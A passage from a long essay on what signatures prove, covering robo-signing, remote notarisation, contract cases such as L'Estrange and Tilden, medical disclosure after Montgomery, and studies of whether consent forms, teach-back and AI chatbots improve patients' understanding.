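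After the testimony became public, GMAC's owner, by then called Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer*, Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, opened an investigation and called the affidavits "a potential fraud on the court". In a New York foreclosure brought by HSBC, a judge found several versions of a loan-servicing company employee's two-letter signature, called her a "known robo-signer", and threatened to sanction the bank's chief executive. The doubts about her signature concerned its authenticity, the one condition that American notarisation is designed to secure.

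### Notaries on a screen

The Uniform Law Commission originally rejected notarisation by video. In its commentary on personal appearance, it explained that even on a live call, a notary could not properly identify someone or judge their capacity and willingness. In 2018 the Commission reversed its position because it considered that technology had improved, and added a section on remote online notarisation. Its *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2021) makes clear that notaries may also administer oaths remotely.

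Under the 2018 rules, the teacher and the notary must be able to see and hear each other in real time. If the notary does not know her and no credible witness can vouch for her, she must pass at least two different types of identity check. One type compares her answers to personal questions with public or private databases. Another analyses the security features of her licence, and a third uses biometrics, such as comparing her face with a stored image. The notary must also confirm that both of them are looking at the same document, and must state on the certificate that the act took place remotely. The session must be recorded, and the suggested retention period is ten years.

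States have moved at different speeds on remote notarisation. California has passed a law allowing it, but the main part takes effect only when the state's computer system is ready or on 1 January 2030, whichever comes first. Germany allows recording by video in limited cases. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer elektronischen Präsenzbeurkundung* (2025), would replace the paper with an electronic document while still requiring the parties to attend in person.

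The Commission claims in its commentary that database questions and licence analysis identify people at least as well as a face-to-face meeting. This may be right for a stranger with a crudely forged licence, since software can examine security features that a notary in a shop would miss. The database questions are much weaker against a relative. The teacher's son knows her old addresses and which bank gave her a mortgage, and he also has the most to gain from her deed.

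The claim also dates from 2018, before software that puts one person's face and voice on another in a live call was widely available. Such software can undermine the notary's comparison of the face on the screen with the photograph on the licence, and it may defeat a biometric check as well. A thief would need other means to answer database questions or forge a licence, but stolen identity records may be enough for both. If two checks each let through 5% of impostors and fail independently, one impostor in 400 passes both, but if the same stolen records defeat both checks, the figure could be as high as one in 20. The model statute requires two different types of check, but checks of different types do not necessarily fail independently.

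The recording is the best safeguard against an ordinary impostor, because the real owner can play it in court to show that the woman on the screen is someone else. If the impostor used a good synthetic video, however, the recording could count against the owner. It would show her own face and voice agreeing to the deed, and she would need an expert to prove that she was never on the call. If the impostor had instead signed in person at a notary's office in Fresno, the journal would contain the impostor's thumbprint.

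## Disclosure and the signed consent form

Even when a notary has identified a signer correctly, the signature does not show what she knew about the deal. That knowledge mostly does not matter in contract law, so a customer who signs a contract is usually bound by its terms even if she never read them. A patient who signs a consent form, however, can still sue the surgeon for failing to mention a risk. The rules differ because courts use the signatures for different purposes. In a contract, the signature settles who bears the loss if a term turns out badly. In a claim about medical consent, the court examines what the doctor told the patient.

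### Terms nobody read

The owner of a café in Llandudno, Wales, agreed to buy a cigarette machine from two visiting salesmen. She signed a "Sales Agreement" without reading it, believing it was an order form. The machine did not work properly and she sued, but a clause in small print excluded every implied warranty, including any promise that it would be fit for use. In *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934), the Divisional Court ruled for the seller. Lord Justice Scrutton held that, without fraud or misrepresentation, a signed contract binds the signer, and it is "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not".

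Four years later the Privy Council explained the reason more exactly in *Martin Cashin and others Vs. Peter J. Cashin* (1938), an appeal from Newfoundland. If a signer can read, has had ample opportunity to do so and has not been misled, the deed binds him "because he has chosen to execute it", whether or not he understood it. On this view a signature allocates risk. The café owner could have read the clause, or refused to sign until she had, so she bears the loss if it surprises her. A court can enforce the contract even if it accepts that she did not know what was in it.

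The High Court of Australia gave the fullest modern defence of the rule in *Toll (FGCT) Pty Ltd v Alphapharm Pty Ltd* (2004). Finemores, a transport company, had let a consignment of flu vaccine get too cold in storage, and the health authority rejected it. The trial judge awarded A$683,061.86 in damages. Finemores relied on an exclusion clause on the back of its credit application. A medical wholesaler's representative had signed the front, directly below a request to read the conditions overleaf, without reading them. Two lower courts held that Finemores should have done more to draw attention to the clause, but the High Court disagreed.

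The High Court of Australia reasoned that a reasonable reader would take a signature on a contract to mean that the signer either has read and approved the terms or "is willing to take the chance of being bound" by them. The other party cannot tell which is true and does not need to know. The court also quoted the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who took up the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's question of whether a signature is conclusive evidence of agreement or is itself the agreement. If it were ordinary evidence, a signer could rebut it by proving that he never read the page. Courts do not let him, so in practice they treat signing as the agreement itself.

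Much of the case for the rule is that banks, buyers and insurers rely on signed documents without meeting the people who signed them. "I didn't read it" is also easy to claim and hard to disprove, and an Australian chief justice warned in 1948 that weakening the rule would "make chaos of every-day business transactions". But the rule can be harsh. In 1878 an English court held a cattle owner to an exclusion clause in a railway contract that his drover, who could not read, had signed.

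### Terms the other side had to point out

The rule has limits even in contract. Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial law, reproduces a judgment about a woman who left a garment with a cleaner. The shop assistant told her that the form she was signing excluded liability for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins, but it excluded liability for any damage, however caused. The trial judge considered the assistant's statement an innocent misrepresentation, which was enough to take the case outside Scrutton's rule.

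Canadian courts have gone further. John Clendenning rented a car from Tilden Rent-A-Car at Vancouver airport and paid an extra $2 a day for what the clerk called "full non-deductible coverage". LawNow's *Whatever Happened to Tilden Rent a Car* recounts that the clerk watched him sign without reading. Clendenning later drove into a pole after an evening of drinking and pleaded guilty to a driving offence. Tilden refused to cover the damage because the contract prohibited driving after drinking any alcohol, "whatever be the quantity". That clause was on the back, in type so faint that it was hardly legible on the customer's copy, according to Opolsky and Guest (2020), in *You're making a bad deal*.

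In 1978 the Ontario Court of Appeal refused, by two votes to one, to enforce the clause. *Just Click Here* (Beishuizen, 2005) quotes the majority's rule. A company often knows, or ought to know, that a customer's signature does not represent his true intention. In such cases, it cannot rely on a harsh and unexpected term unless it first took reasonable steps to point it out.

This fits the reliance argument better than it may seem. Finemores could not have known that the wholesaler's representative had skipped the conditions, but Tilden's clerk saw Clendenning skip them, so the company could hardly say that his signature had led it to think he approved of them. The High Court of Australia's other possibility, that a person who signs without reading is accepting the risk, would still count against Clendenning. But he had just paid extra for full coverage, which suggests that he did not mean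 to take a risk on the conditions.

The same Ontario court extended the idea to a business in 2020. The owner of a drug store had agreed to take a telemedicine studio from a supplier, Medview. A few days later a representative of a leasing company, Macquarie, brought her a lease for the equipment. She mistook it for a copy of the Medview agreement and signed in a hurry. Unlike that agreement, the lease could not be cancelled. She made payments for almost a year, then stopped when she learned that Medview's service lacked regulatory approval. Macquarie sued for about $90,000 and won in the lower court because she had signed the lease. The appeal judges held that Macquarie should have explained to her that she would have to keep paying even if Medview defaulted.

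Opolsky and Guest point out that the court called such clauses "commonplace". It objected to this one because the signer was given two densely printed pages, with no legal advice and no chance to negotiate. A leasing company therefore cannot tell from its form alone whether a court will enforce it. The High Court of Australia had made much the same complaint about notice rules when it doubted that judges could say in advance which terms are unusual or onerous.

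The idea that a signer could always have read the terms is hardest to defend for online contracts. Beishuizen counted 52 pages of agreements that a person had to accept in 2005 to open a Hotmail account. In 1999, in a claim on behalf of about 89,000 Canadians, an Ontario judge upheld a clause that sent every dispute under a similar Microsoft contract to the courts of Washington State. The judge reasoned that the clause was not fine print because all the terms were in the same format. That answers an objection to small type, but the Tilden majority had asked companies to draw attention to harsh terms, not just to print them legibly.

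### What a doctor has to disclose

Most of the reasons for holding the café owner to her contract do not apply to a patient's consent form. The seller had only the café owner's signature to rely on, but a surgeon knows what she told her patient and cannot have been misled about it by the patient's signature. Nobody buys or lends in reliance on a consent form. The café owner could also have protected herself by reading the clause, whereas a patient cannot read about a risk that the form leaves out. Finally, the salesmen had no duty to explain the small print, whereas a doctor does have a duty to explain, and the dispute is usually about whether she did.

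American courts were the first to develop the modern form of a doctor's duty to disclose risks. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding about treatment. The court rejected medical custom as the standard because what doctors usually disclose may be less than patients need.

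British courts resisted the American approach for decades. Under the *Bolam* test, which dates from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In *Sidaway* (1985), most of the judges in the House of Lords applied some version of that test to warnings about risk. Lord Bridge, one of those judges, saw the logic of the American approach but thought it impractical. He and others accepted that a doctor must answer a patient's direct question truthfully, which gave patients who knew enough to ask a stronger right to be told than those who did not.

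Nadine Montgomery's case exposed the weakness of that position. She had insulin-dependent diabetes and was expecting a large baby in 1999. The chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth (an emergency called shoulder dystocia) was about 9–10%. She told her obstetrician more than once that she was worried about delivering the baby. The obstetrician did not mention shoulder dystocia, and testified that she generally withheld this risk because women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean section. The shoulders got stuck, and the baby was gravely injured by lack of oxygen. The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim. They concentrated on the very small risk of severe injury to the baby, and one court held that expressing general worries did not amount to asking a question.

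The UK Supreme Court, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), reversed them and abandoned the *Bolam* test for this purpose. A doctor must now take reasonable care to ensure that the patient is aware of any material risks of the treatment she recommends, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material in either of two situations:

1. A reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.
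2. The doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to do so.

The justices declined to set a percentage above which doctors must disclose a risk. They cited an Australian patient who was already blind in one eye and faced a small risk of blindness in the other, which was far more serious for her than for someone with sight in both eyes. A doctor may stay silent if the patient does not want to know, if disclosure would seriously harm her health, or if an emergency leaves no time. The justices warned doctors not to use the exception for harm to steer patients away from choices the doctors dislike.

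The judges in *Montgomery* also described the duty as a dialogue whose aim is for the patient to understand her condition and options. A doctor does not fulfil it by bombarding her with technical information, "let alone by routinely demanding her signature on a consent form". But the legal duty is one of reasonable care, so a doctor who explains the risks clearly and checks for questions has probably complied even if the patient goes home confused. *Montgomery* therefore brings the law closer to requiring that patients understand, but does not make their understanding the legal test.

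The duty to mention alternatives left open whose opinion determines what counts as an alternative. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with a man who had been admitted to hospital twice with chest pains, because in her professional judgment they were not appropriate. He died, and his family argued that he should have had the choice. The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the professional practice test (*Bolam*, with the later qualification that the professional opinion must withstand logical analysis) determines which treatments are reasonable alternatives. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that the doctor may not then mention only the reasonable alternative she prefers.

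Suppose a patient's condition has five possible treatments, and his doctor, with responsible medical support, considers two of them reasonable for him. She must discuss both, with their material risks, but not the other three. Another doctor might reasonably include a third and would also be complying with the law. This seems workable, since a duty to discuss every treatment that some doctor might offer would bring back the bombardment criticised in *Montgomery*. But a patient cannot tell from a form listing "alternatives discussed" how many options the doctor ruled out beforehand.

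### Signed forms that failed

A signed medical consent form can prove that the patient agreed to the operation, and without that agreement surgery is an unlawful touching. But a court will also consider what the patient was told before signing. In *Chatterton v Gerson*, a 1981 English case, Mr Justice Bristow said that if a patient signed a standard form and nobody had explained the operation, her consent would exist "in form only, not in reality". He ruled against the patient who had sued because her doctor had explained the procedure in broad terms.

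Claims about undisclosed risks are usually brought in negligence, where a signed consent form proves less. Jerry Canterbury, the patient in the 1972 American case, was 19 when a surgeon operated on his back. The surgeon did not mention a risk of paralysis that he later put at about 1%. When Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, he said it was no more serious than any other. She reached the hospital after the operation and signed a consent form there, too late for it to inform anyone's decision. The day after surgery, her son fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. The trial judge stopped the case before it reached the jury, but the appeals court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether the surgeon should have disclosed the risk.

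In *Birch v University College London Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2008), doctors wanted to examine the blood vessels in Mrs Birch's brain and proposed a catheter angiogram, in which they thread a tube through an artery and inject dye. They told her that it carried a stroke risk of about 1%, and she signed the consent form. She then had a stroke. The judge found the hospital liable because nobody had discussed with her the option of an MRI scan, which did not carry that risk. Her signature was genuine, she gave it before the procedure, and she had heard the correct figure, but she lacked the comparison with MRI that would have made 1% look high.

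An auditor checking the hospital's paperwork for a signature, a date and a named risk would have found all three and could easily have missed that omission.

### The case for letting a form count

Doctors may reasonably ask what to do if even an accurate signed form can fail. In some American states, a signed form in prescribed terms creates a statutory presumption that the doctor made a valid disclosure, and a patient who says otherwise has to overcome it. English courts similarly presume that a person who made a rational, properly executed will had capacity.

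The first argument for such a presumption is that memories of the conversation are unreliable. A surgeon who sees 400 patients a year and is sued by one of them six years later has had about 2,400 other conversations in the meantime, and can probably testify only to what she usually says. The patient has one conversation to remember, but later events affect how she remembers it. After a rare complication, she may sincerely believe that a warning would have changed her mind, or that she never had one. The court in *Canterbury* shared this concern, so it asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided rather than accepting the patient's own word for it.

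*Montgomery* shows how much the outcome of a case can depend on luck. The trial judge suspected that hindsight had coloured Mrs Montgomery's account and did not accept that she would have chosen a caesarean. The UK Supreme Court overturned that finding, largely because the obstetrician had testified that Mrs Montgomery would have asked for one. Few defendants are so candid, and if the obstetrician had been more guarded, the court would have had to weigh the word of an injured child's mother against that of her doctor.

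With a prescribed form, doctors also know in advance what to disclose. The justices in *Montgomery* conceded that their test would make lawsuits less predictable, but accepted this to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. They also argued, plausibly but without citing figures, that patients who know an outcome is uncertain may be less inclined to sue.

A standard list of risks describes an average patient. A list for eye surgery can include blindness in one eye, but the people who drafted it cannot know which patient has only one working eye, who sings for a living, or who would accept a good deal of pain to avoid a general anaesthetic. A presumption is therefore easiest to defend for the common risks of a common operation, where a list can be nearly complete and the main danger is faulty memory. It is hardest to defend on the second part of the *Montgomery* test, which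 concerns what this particular patient cared about. If the patient can rebut the presumption with evidence of a conversation about those concerns, the form saves time in ordinary cases and does not determine the outcome of unusual ones.

### Forms and conversations

The most common objection to consent forms is that they replace the discussion they are meant to record. Birthrights, a British charity concerned with rights in pregnancy and childbirth, argued in guidance issued in 2026 that a form shifts attention from explaining the options to getting a signature. When time is short, finding a pen or logging into a slow computer system may take the place of the conversation. A form may also frighten a woman out of a choice she is entitled to make, which would make her consent less voluntary. According to Birthrights, some hospital trusts have been using more forms because they mistakenly believe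 that forms give legal protection, when a proper conversation recorded in the notes would do just as well.

The guidance was a response to the death of Poppy Lomas in October 2022, seven days after she was born. Her mother, who had previously had a caesarean, chose to give birth at home against medical advice. In *Poppy Lomas*, Walker (2026), the senior coroner for North London, reported his concern that in such cases nobody considers asking the patient to sign a form that clearly sets out the risks. He also criticised the usual phrase for these births, "out of guidance", because it may not convey how serious the decision is.

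NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, said in its *Response to a Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) that it would be "legally difficult" to produce a specific document for patients who decline advice. It did not explain why. It said that professionals should instead document the discussion, their concerns and the care the patient will accept. NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) was more open to the idea, and promised to consider consent forms in new standards for home births, which it expected to set out by autumn 2026. It also stated that maternity services do not currently use such forms for any place of birth, which is hard to reconcile with the growing use that Birthrights describes. Perhaps some trusts have introduced forms without a national policy.

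Everybody in this dispute wants a written record, and they disagree only about whether the patient should sign it. Birthrights supports its side with legal argument and a hypothetical example of a woman who accepts an induction because a form scares her. It gives no count of conversations that forms have cut short. Its point about time is still persuasive, because a hurried midwife who must get a signature and ought to have a discussion will probably prioritize the signature.

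The best argument for a consent form is that it can make the discussion more likely. Mr Justice Bristow, who refused to treat a signature as proof of consent, also called the standard form a valuable reminder of the need for an explanation. A tired registrar who has to fill in a box headed "alternatives" may remember to mention the MRI scan. The patient's signature also shows that the patient had a chance to see the record and correct it before anything went wrong, which the doctor's notes alone do not show.

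A consent form is better evidence of a good discussion when it is hard to complete without one. Staff can get a signature on a preprinted list of risks after almost any discussion, so the signature is weak evidence that the discussion was good. A doctor who must instead write down why the patient prefers this option to the others, in the patient's own terms, will struggle to do so after a poor discussion, which makes the entry better evidence. But the entry also takes longer to write, and staff under pressure will learn to copy in a stock phrase, which is as uninformative as the signed list.

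Even a carefully completed form might not have helped Poppy Lomas. Walker found that about an hour and a half before the birth, the midwives heard Poppy's heart rate slow twice. They did not discuss this or a return to hospital with her mother, an omission he called likely to be "a really serious failure to provide basic medical care". A form signed during the pregnancy could have set out the general risks of a home birth after a caesarean, but it could not have told her mother about the slowed heart rate, which mattered most to her decision and which only the midwives could have explained during labour.

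## Understanding and how it can be tested

Suppose a retired bus driver has had a small stroke, and her hospital invites her to join a drug trial. Everyone in the trial takes aspirin. Half also take a new drug that may prevent a second stroke, and the other half take a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. A computer assigns patients to the two groups at random. Page six of the consent form explains all this, and she signs.

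The patient has received the information because she was given page six. If she can tell her daughter that evening that "a computer picks", she also recalls it. She understands it if she can work out what follows from it, such as that her neurologist can't move her to the new drug even if he thinks it would suit her. But she might do all of this and still believe that he wouldn't have suggested the trial unless he expected her to get the real drug. In that case, she has not seen that the information applies to her.

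A trial participant's signature on a consent form shows at most that she received it. An interviewer can test her recall by asking how the trial decides who gets the drug, and her understanding by asking whether her neurologist could switch her to it, since the form may not answer that directly. To test whether she applies the information to herself, the interviewer can ask what she expects to be taking next week, and why.

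Most research tests only recall. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 questionnaire studies of trial participants, and all but one tested what people remembered of the consent material. In the exception, participants could look up the answers. Recall can be a poor guide to understanding. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% of participants correctly answered the one question that required an inference. The size of that gap means little because a single question may just be a hard one, but its direction is what one would expect if people can recall more information than they can apply.

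### What people who signed had understood

The fullest evidence comes from clinical trials, where participants normally sign a form before they join. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants or their parents. About three quarters (75.8%) understood that they could leave the trial at any time, and 74.7% understood that joining was voluntary. Only 53.3% understood the placebo and 52.1% understood randomisation. Some 67.0% understood the risks and side effects, but only 54.9% could name at least one.

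The results behind these averages vary widely. In the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, the share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% in an Argentine rheumatology study to 96% in one group in an American study of an HIV vaccine. In Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones knew that taking part in a malaria vaccine trial was voluntary. Some of this variation must come from the wording of the questions and the quality of the explanations, so 52% is not a reliable estimate of the bus driver's own chance of understanding page six.

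Someone who fails a test may also have understood the form when she signed it and forgotten it since. Some researchers tested participants within an hour, and others waited years. Tam and colleagues found that people tested later were less likely to name a risk or to understand confidentiality. They found no such effect for randomisation or placebo, which suggests that forgetting does not explain the two lowest scores. But only 15 studies asked about placebo, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect there.

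The format of the questions probably affects scores in the opposite direction. Participants who had to answer in their own words did worse on questions about the trial's purpose, its voluntary nature and the freedom to withdraw than those who chose from a list. This is likely because people can guess from a list. If every test had been a single true-or-false question, and everyone who did not know the answer had guessed, a pass rate of 75.8% would mean that only about 52% knew it.

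Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years, despite many efforts to improve consent. Perhaps trials became more complicated as fast as explanations got better, or researchers did not try hard enough. The reviewers also acknowledge that their data may have been too limited to detect a real improvement.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that ordinary patients understand even less than trial participants, because trial staff explain more thoroughly. The one direct comparison here gives that idea little support. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* compared patients inside and outside trials at the same cancer centre, and 20% of each group could not correctly name their cancer.

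Most of those patients had reported high comprehension. In the Argentine study, too, 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. Many consent forms end with a sentence such as "I have read and understood the above". An honest signer can agree to this and be mistaken, because it relies on the same self-assessment that these patients got wrong.

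### How much of the form people read

*Interactive Informed Consent* describes a study in which 1,312 people in an emergency department agreed to take part in a survey about partner violence. A research assistant first described the study to them from a script, which gave them less reason to read the two-page consent form carefully. Only 53% read the form at all, and most of those spent less than a minute on it. In an older study of American veterans' hospitals, 28% of the patients with signed consent forms on file did not know that they were research subjects.

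People give a more favourable account of themselves when researchers ask them afterwards. In the Argentine study, 83.5% recalled reading the whole form. In a Canadian study, 18% admitted not finishing the information letter, and 10% said they had been afraid to ask questions. That fear weakens the usual defence of long forms, which is that patients can always ask about them.

Real forms are often much longer than two pages. One that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used in a stroke-prevention trial ran to 21 pages and 7,080 words, which would take an average adult about half an hour to read. A patient who returns it signed after five minutes has probably not read it, so a record of when she received and returned the form would be better evidence of whether she was informed than her signature.

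### Better forms and longer conversations

Researchers have used randomised trials to test ways of improving understanding since 1969. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 of these attempts. To combine results from tests with different scales, it used the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores.

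The pooled difference for simpler or better-designed forms was 1.73. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an improved form would score higher than about 96% of those with the ordinary one. Most consent forms could not be improved this much. Most of the trials asked volunteers to imagine joining a study, and in the three pooled trials that took place within real research, the difference fell to 0.57, with a margin of error that included zero. Across all the trials of forms that Nishimura and colleagues list, scores rose significantly in 8 of 15 simulated comparisons but in only 1 of 7 real ones. In that one, the researchers had changed the decision as well as the form, by asking new mothers to opt out of a study instead of opting in.

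Longer discussions did better in real settings, though few trials tested them. The review gives their pooled effect as 0.53 in its abstract and 1.03 in its results, with no explanation for the difference. The individual trials below are easier to interpret. All of them involved real research, and the scores are average percentages of correct answers.

| What researchers tried | Who took part | Usual procedure | New procedure |
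|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler form (2003) | 207 cancer patients | 69% | 72% (not significant) |
| Video instead of the form (2003) | 221 cancer patients and healthy volunteers | 68% | 73% (not significant) |
| Extra talk with the enrolling doctor (1994) | 113 patients with HIV | 60% | 63% (not significant) |
| Extra phone call from a cancer nurse (1996) | 230 cancer patients | 66% | 83% |
| Quiz, repeated up to three times after mistakes (1983) | 100 elderly volunteers | 69% | 89% |

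The nurse's phone call produced the most impressive result in the table. It was a separate conversation, and by then patients had perhaps had time to find out what they did not understand. The extra talk with the doctor had almost no effect, so more time does not help by itself. The repeated quiz also produced a large gain, but some of it may come from practice with those particular questions.

A newer trial provides stronger evidence for simpler forms. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave 334 American adults one of three consent forms for the same stroke trial. One group read the company's 21-page original, a second read a 14-page version with shorter sentences, plainer words and tables of risks, and a third read a three-page form based on a US Food and Drug Administration template. The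 14-page group answered 79.3% of 14 questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for the original group and 69.3% for the three-page group. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

The result fits the idea that a form can be too short as well as too long, but the trial cannot separate the effect of cutting from that of plainer language, because the 14-page form was both shorter and plainer. The participants were also members of an online panel who imagined being patients, and a timer on each page encouraged them to read it, whereas a frightened patient with a paper form can turn to the last page and sign. At least 93% of each of the three groups felt well informed, even though readers of the original form got about a third of the questions wrong.

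Consent forms written for a specific operation have a mixed record. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* describes a randomised trial of 100 British men about to have prostate surgery. Those who signed a form specific to the operation estimated their chance of needing another one more accurately (a median of 30%, against 10% with the general form), but they were no better at judging how likely the surgery was to relieve their symptoms. This result is reasonable, since a form can include a number that the surgeon might forget to mention.

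Video has produced inconsistent results. The pooled effect in the 2013 review was small and could have been due to chance. More recently, von Hertzberg-Boelch, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *An informational video for informed consent improves patient comprehension*, reported a gain before hip replacements, while the paediatric rheumatology researchers found no difference between video and paper. *Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty* also reports a gain, but its groups, described as randomised, had surgery in different months, so other changes at the hospital could explain it. *Video-assisted informed consent in cardiac imaging*, a trial before heart scans, suggests that video may have a more modest use in getting patients to go through the consent form. In that trial, 86% of patients who saw one of the videos did so, compared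 with 67% of those who saw none.

### Asking the signer to explain

Teach-back, like the repeated quiz, both raises understanding and checks it in the person about to sign. Most of the methods described so far only try to raise it. In teach-back, the clinician explains the procedure, asks the patient to say in her own words what will happen, corrects any mistakes and asks again until she gets it right. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, recommend starting with a phrase such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient does not feel tested. In its *Informed Consent* standard, the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, expects clinicians to use teach-back to check that patients know what will be done, why, and what the main risks are.

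The evidence that teach-back improves surgical patients' understanding is thin. In the main randomised trial, from 2010, patients facing one of four operations used a web-based consent tool. For half of them, the tool prompted the clinician to run a teach-back before the patient signed. Those patients averaged 71.4% on a later questionnaire, and the others averaged 68.2%. The difference was statistically significant, but on a test of about 25 questions it was less than one extra correct answer. A related method did better with patients awaiting spinal surgery. They took a 27-item true-or-false test, saw their corrected answers and then discussed them with a nurse by telephone. They knew more than a control group when they entered hospital, and still did six months after the operation.

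The small gain in the 2010 trial measures how well teach-back works as a way of teaching. Teach-back can also show whether a particular patient has understood, even if the average score doesn't go up. If the bus driver explains that her neurologist will choose her pills, he learns before she signs that she has misunderstood, and he can explain again or put off the decision. Her signature would not have revealed the mistake. A question about the size of the debt likewise gave the bank better evidence than its guarantor's signature, and an open question should do better still because it is harder to answer correctly by luck.

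This check works only if the clinician asks for more than repetition. A patient can correctly answer "A computer picks" without understanding anything. The neurologist would learn more by asking what she would do if she felt worse after a month and wanted the real drug. He also has to decide what counts as a pass. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study published in 2026, reports an average score of 6.81 out of 8 and cautions that nobody has validated a cut-off for its test. A patient who scores seven out of eight may still have missed the question about whether she might get a placebo. Requiring her to correctly answer a few questions that could change her decision would be more useful than a high average on a long quiz.

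Clinicians also overestimate how often they use teach-back. Seely and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time, rising to 53% after training. A ticked box marked "teach-back completed" would therefore be weak evidence, for much the same reason as a signature. A note of the patient's own answer would be much stronger, because a reader could check whether it was right.

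### Consent material from AI

A hospital that cannot spare a nurse for an extra phone call may be tempted to use a chatbot instead. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in consent. Most graded a model's text and did not test patients. The review lists four randomised trials in its table but describes results from three.

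In the first trial, patients due for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, either received the usual explanation from a doctor or asked GPT-3 their questions. The chatbot group understood the risks significantly better and was about equally satisfied. This is the best evidence in the review that a chatbot can improve understanding. In the second, men considering a vasectomy talked to GPT-4 before seeing the doctor. Their consultations took 7.7 minutes on average, against 10.6 for the others, and the review reports better understanding, 8.8 against 6.7. But that score was the clinician's impression, and a man who has rehearsed the vocabulary with a chatbot can sound better informed than he is. The third trial, with patients awaiting knee replacements, found lower anxiety and greater satisfaction among those who used ChatGPT. Neither measures understanding, and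 a patient may be calmer because she missed the worst risk.

Dababneh and colleagues had some concerns about bias in the randomised trials, mainly because patients and staff inevitably knew who was using a chatbot. The search ended in February 2025, so the models are old, and findings such as serious medical errors in 1.3% of one chatbot's answers about spinal surgery may not hold for current systems. Even with newer models, patients still need to be tested directly.

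The evidence for rewriting forms has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4 cut the median reading level of forms from 15 academic medical centres from grade 13.9, roughly university level, to grade 8.9. None of the studies of AI-edited surgical forms that it discusses showed that patients understood more. Simplifying a sentence can also remove an important qualification. In a Korean study of consent for liver surgery, the edited text was easier to read, but reviewers rated its descriptions of risk lower.

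AI may be more useful for writing comprehension tests than for writing consent forms. According to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, researchers used GPT-4 to summarize consent forms for cancer trials and write multiple-choice questions about them. More than 80% of the people surveyed said the summaries had improved their understanding, but this kind of self-report has proved unreliable. The questions agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. If that agreement holds up, a hospital could have a draft quiz for every form it uses at little cost, and a clinician would only need to check the questions.

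### Whether disclosure can work at all

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think that such repairs miss the problem. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) they attack mandated disclosure, the practice of legally requiring one party to inform another before a decision, in medicine, lending and consumer contracts alike. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Lawmakers require disclosure so that people who face unfamiliar and complicated choices will make better ones.
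2. This works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, the discloser presents them well, and the recipient reads, understands and uses them.
3. These steps often fail. Lawmakers add items and rarely remove any, disclosers write to protect themselves, and many people don't read, can't follow what they read, or would rather not decide in this way.
4. Simpler documents cannot solve this, because the choices really are complicated. A full disclosure overwhelms people, and a short one omits things that matter.
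5. Disclosures also pile up, so even a good one competes with all the others for attention.

Therefore mandated disclosure generally fails, and better forms will not rescue it.

The consent studies support much of the third premise, at least about reading and understanding, but they fit the fourth less well. Readers of the 14-page stroke form, which had 44% fewer words than the original, understood more. The three-page version is better evidence for Ben-Shahar and Schneider, since more of its readers wanted further information about the trial's procedures. Consent trials can hardly test the fifth premise, because they usually give each person one form, while a patient entering hospital may sign several in a morning.

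The conclusion also depends on what counts as failure. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review of 14 studies, in which giving people more information and more time to reflect tended to go with a lower rate of consent. Some people seem to have used the information or the extra time to decide against taking part. A disclosure that half its readers misunderstand may still be worthwhile if it keeps a few of them out of a trial they would have regretted joining. The duty to disclose also gives a patient a legal claim against a doctor who withholds a warning, whether or not most patients would have remembered it. The case against disclosure as a policy is therefore incomplete, but the evidence behind it is enough to show that we can't infer that someone understood a document from the fact that she received and signed it.

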